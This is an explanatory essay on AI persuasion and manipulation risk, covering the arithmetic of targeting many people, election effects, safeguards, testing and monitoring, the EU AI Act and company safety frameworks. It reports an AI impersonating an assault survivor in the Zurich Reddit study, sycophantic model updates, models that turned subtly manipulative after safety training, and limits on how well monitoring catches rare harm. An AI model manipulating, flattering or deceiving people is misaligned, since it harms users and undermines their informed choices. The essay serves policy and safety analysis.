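In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. AI systems already beat elite debaters in short written conversations about politics, which is superhuman persuasion if the term means persuading better than the best people. But no measured effect comes close to superhuman persuasion in the stronger sense of convincing almost anyone of almost anything.

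AI Impacts thinks the limit on how well AI could manipulate people may be fairly low. It argues that, because of chaos, rules of thumb may be the best way to predict a person more than a second ahead. More intelligence can still help to find better rules, but each increase helps less than the one before.

This argument implies a limit on how well an AI system can understand a person. But the AI systems beat the debaters mainly by writing faster, and neural chaos does not slow them down. Sending many messages to many people may also have a large total effect, even if each message has little effect on any one person.

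### What an attacker needs

The danger depends on six things an attacker may have. AI systems improve all of them, but chaos limits only some:

| What the attacker needs | What AI systems add | What chaos limits |
|---|---|---|
| a good model of the target | predictions from millions of recorded choices | a copy that matches the brain for more than about a second |
| a rich channel | conversation, voices and video made on demand | precise control of brain activity through the senses |
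| feedback | an immediate response to every reply | very little, because each reply corrects the last forecast |
| time | months of contact at low cost | effects that exist only in ongoing brain activity |
| repeated attempts | many versions of a message | plans whose steps are all fixed in advance |
| a choice of whom to approach | a way to sort people by likely response | almost nothing |

An attacker can build a basic model of someone from their public posts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes how University of Zurich researchers spent months posting AI-written replies in a forum where people invite others to change their views. The researchers used a second language model to infer each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. According to the forum's moderators, the AI also pretended to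 be a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot can be harder than persuading them once they do. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, estimates that a moderately funded campaign could run persuasive chatbots for a few weeks with about $50,000 of computing. But the campaign might struggle to get voters to talk for long, and the researchers whose work Olson discusses had to pay their participants. A company whose assistant people already use every day does not have this problem, and neither does anyone who secretly alters that assistant.

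### One person, a thousand people and an electorate

Suppose that an approach works on 2 percent of people and that each person's response is independent of the others. One named person then has a 98 percent chance of resisting. If the attacker approaches n people, the chance that at least one gives way is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| People approached | Chance that at least one gives way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
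| 10 | 18 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |
| 1,000 | almost 100 percent |

An attacker who needs a password from any one of a thousand employees will therefore almost certainly get it, although each employee is probably safe and nobody can predict which one will give way. Choosing the targets helps even more. If the attacker can find a group in which 20 percent give way, approaching just ten people in it succeeds 89 percent of the time.

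Trying the same person ten times may be much less effective than trying ten people. If an attempt works on 2 percent of people, trying ten people gives an 18 percent chance of at least one success. Ten tries on one person, each on a different day, give the same chance if success depends on the person's mood that day. But if 2 percent of people are always susceptible and the rest never are, the chance stays at 2 percent however many times the same person is tried.

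A small average effect can also matter in an election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one American in 25 changed their stated voting intention after talking with a partisan chatbot, and that a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. If 5 percent of 10 million voters, or 500,000 people, had such a conversation a month before an election, 20,000 would switch at that rate. If a third of the switches lasted, about 6,700 would remain on election day. Each switch between two candidates changes the gap by two votes, so the margin would move by about 13,000 votes, or 0.13 percentage points.

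That would decide only an extremely close election. If all 10 million voters used an assistant with the same slant, the margin would move by about 2.7 points, enough to decide many more elections. Both figures are probably too high for a real campaign, because people don't always vote the way they say they will and rival campaigns can use chatbots too.

Responses may not be independent when many people use the same system. Noise averages out over a crowd because it varies separately in each brain, but a slant in a shared assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. In the extreme case, an approach has a 2 percent chance of working on all thousand people and otherwise works on none. If their responses were independent, the chance that at least one person gives way would be almost 100 percent. A shared system also helps defenders, because its developer can correct a discovered fault for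 everyone at once.

### Safeguards for people and institutions

Developers can remove one cause of manipulation by not training models to maximise approval or time spent in the app. Such training can produce flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Filtering out manipulative behaviour afterwards is less reliable. In the simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, extra safety training and a second model that screened replies helped in some settings, but in others the trained model became manipulative in subtler ways.

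Sohl-Dickstein goes further and proposes laws and app-store rules against products that have "anomalous effects on human behavior". He admits that a ban covering very addictive apps would be hard to achieve, because companies profit from them. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a normal effect.

Limits on personal data would do little to weaken the persuasion that researchers have measured so far, since a few facts about each person added less than half a point. Such limits are more useful for hiding who is easy to influence. In the simulation, models could identify the susceptible 2 percent of users only because of clues in those users' conversations. An assistant's record of months of private conversation probably reveals much more, so there is a good case for letting users delete it and keeping it from advertisers.

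Requiring several people to approve a decision makes an attack harder, because manipulating one of them is not enough. If two people must approve an act and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being manipulated into it, the chance that both are is 0.04 percent. An attacker who can approach a thousand such pairs still has a 33 percent chance of succeeding with at least one, but with a thousand groups of three the chance falls below 1 percent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people among the controls on access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

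The benefit shrinks if the approvers take advice from the same AI system. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has slanted the assistant they both use and, if it is slanted, each approver gives way half the time. Even if each approver's overall risk stays at 2 percent, the chance that both give way rises to about 0.27 percent, nearly seven times as high as before. At least one approver should therefore check the decision without that assistant.

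A delay before an important act helps because most persuasion fades. But in the contest with expert persuaders, the researchers measured the fading only after several months. Few institutions can make people wait that long, and the results don't show how much a delay of a day or a week would help.

The design of the delay probably matters as well. In the bookshop experiment, learning about the sponsorship led only slightly more buyers to give up their book, so a right to cancel may protect few people. Requiring a second confirmation, and dropping the request if it never comes, should work better because people often leave a default in place. The person should also talk to someone else in the meantime, or the attacker can use the delay to keep persuading them.

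Sohl-Dickstein also proposes a filter, an AI model that rewrites what reaches a person to remove manipulative subtext while keeping the information. This might work against emotional pressure or altered pictures. It would be less useful against a chatbot that persuades with many claims, because even true claims can mislead when they are chosen selectively. Whoever controlled the filter would also gain great influence over the people using it.

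### Testing and monitoring AI systems

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it manipulates people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind measures both how often a model tries manipulative tactics and whether it changes people's minds. The company has published the materials so that others can run the same studies. Developers need both measurements because Akbulut and colleagues found that using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably lead to more influence. A test that only counted appeals to fear or guilt could pass a model that misleads people in other ways.

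Other tests check only whether a model will try to persuade, so they cost less than tests that measure the effect on people. The research group FAR.AI ran tests of this kind for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always complied when asked to argue for controversial positions or conspiracy theories, though less often for clearly harmful causes. In a later test, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests for each new version. Outside groups can also compare companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the startup Gray Swan that uses 17 benchmarks, including one for manipulative "dark patterns".

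A model can become more persuasive after it passes a test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that later training could affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size did, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of models that have been trained further.

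Tests may also be too short to detect manipulation, because flattery and delusions can build up over weeks. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, and called for tests that follow whole conversations.

Monitoring after release can cover those weeks, but rare harm is easy to miss. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer must sample about 30,000 at random to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful conversation. Automated checks can read far more, but they reduce users' privacy and still miss some cases. Reddit said it had detected many of the Zurich researchers' fake accounts, which means some escaped detection. A company's monitoring also doesn't protect users if the company itself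 wants to influence them.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three further conditions hold:

- The system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
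- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that harm people by exploiting their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on subliminal techniques covers the kind of influence with the weakest evidence. The ban on "manipulative or deceptive" techniques is more important, but it leaves gaps because it also requires significant harm and appreciably impaired judgement. A chatbot that changes more than a third of customers' book choices probably does no significant harm. A political slant that changes one vote in 75 could do great harm by deciding an election, yet it might be impossible to show that it appreciably impaired any voter's judgement.

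The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

### How AI companies treat manipulation

OpenAI originally treated persuasion as one of the most serious risks of AI. In its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest level of persuasion risk was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

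In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle the risk through measures such as rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

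Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in his blog post on the change, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that OpenAI is thinking only of "mundane and reversible" harms and that future harms may be neither. The experiments partly support OpenAI, since most measured changes of opinion fade and people respond well to corrections. But a temporary change of opinion can still have lasting effects, for example if it changes how someone votes in an election.

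Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's policies through regulation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules, and it names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The company defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing models beforehand. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at the public, which leaves out attempts to persuade a single official. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* again, this time because a model had come close to the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

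Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, saying the capability was not yet understood well enough.

Google moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI in September 2025, when Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may take into account whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard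 for others.

Google still calls its capability level for manipulation exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. That is reasonable for open propaganda, which people can answer, but less so for a hidden slant. For biological and other weapons, Google also tracks a lower capability level, at which a model could do significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation, although the effects measured so far are more likely to cause significant harm than severe harm.

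Google applied this framework to Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation with independent external testing. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model was approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, a list that did not include manipulation.
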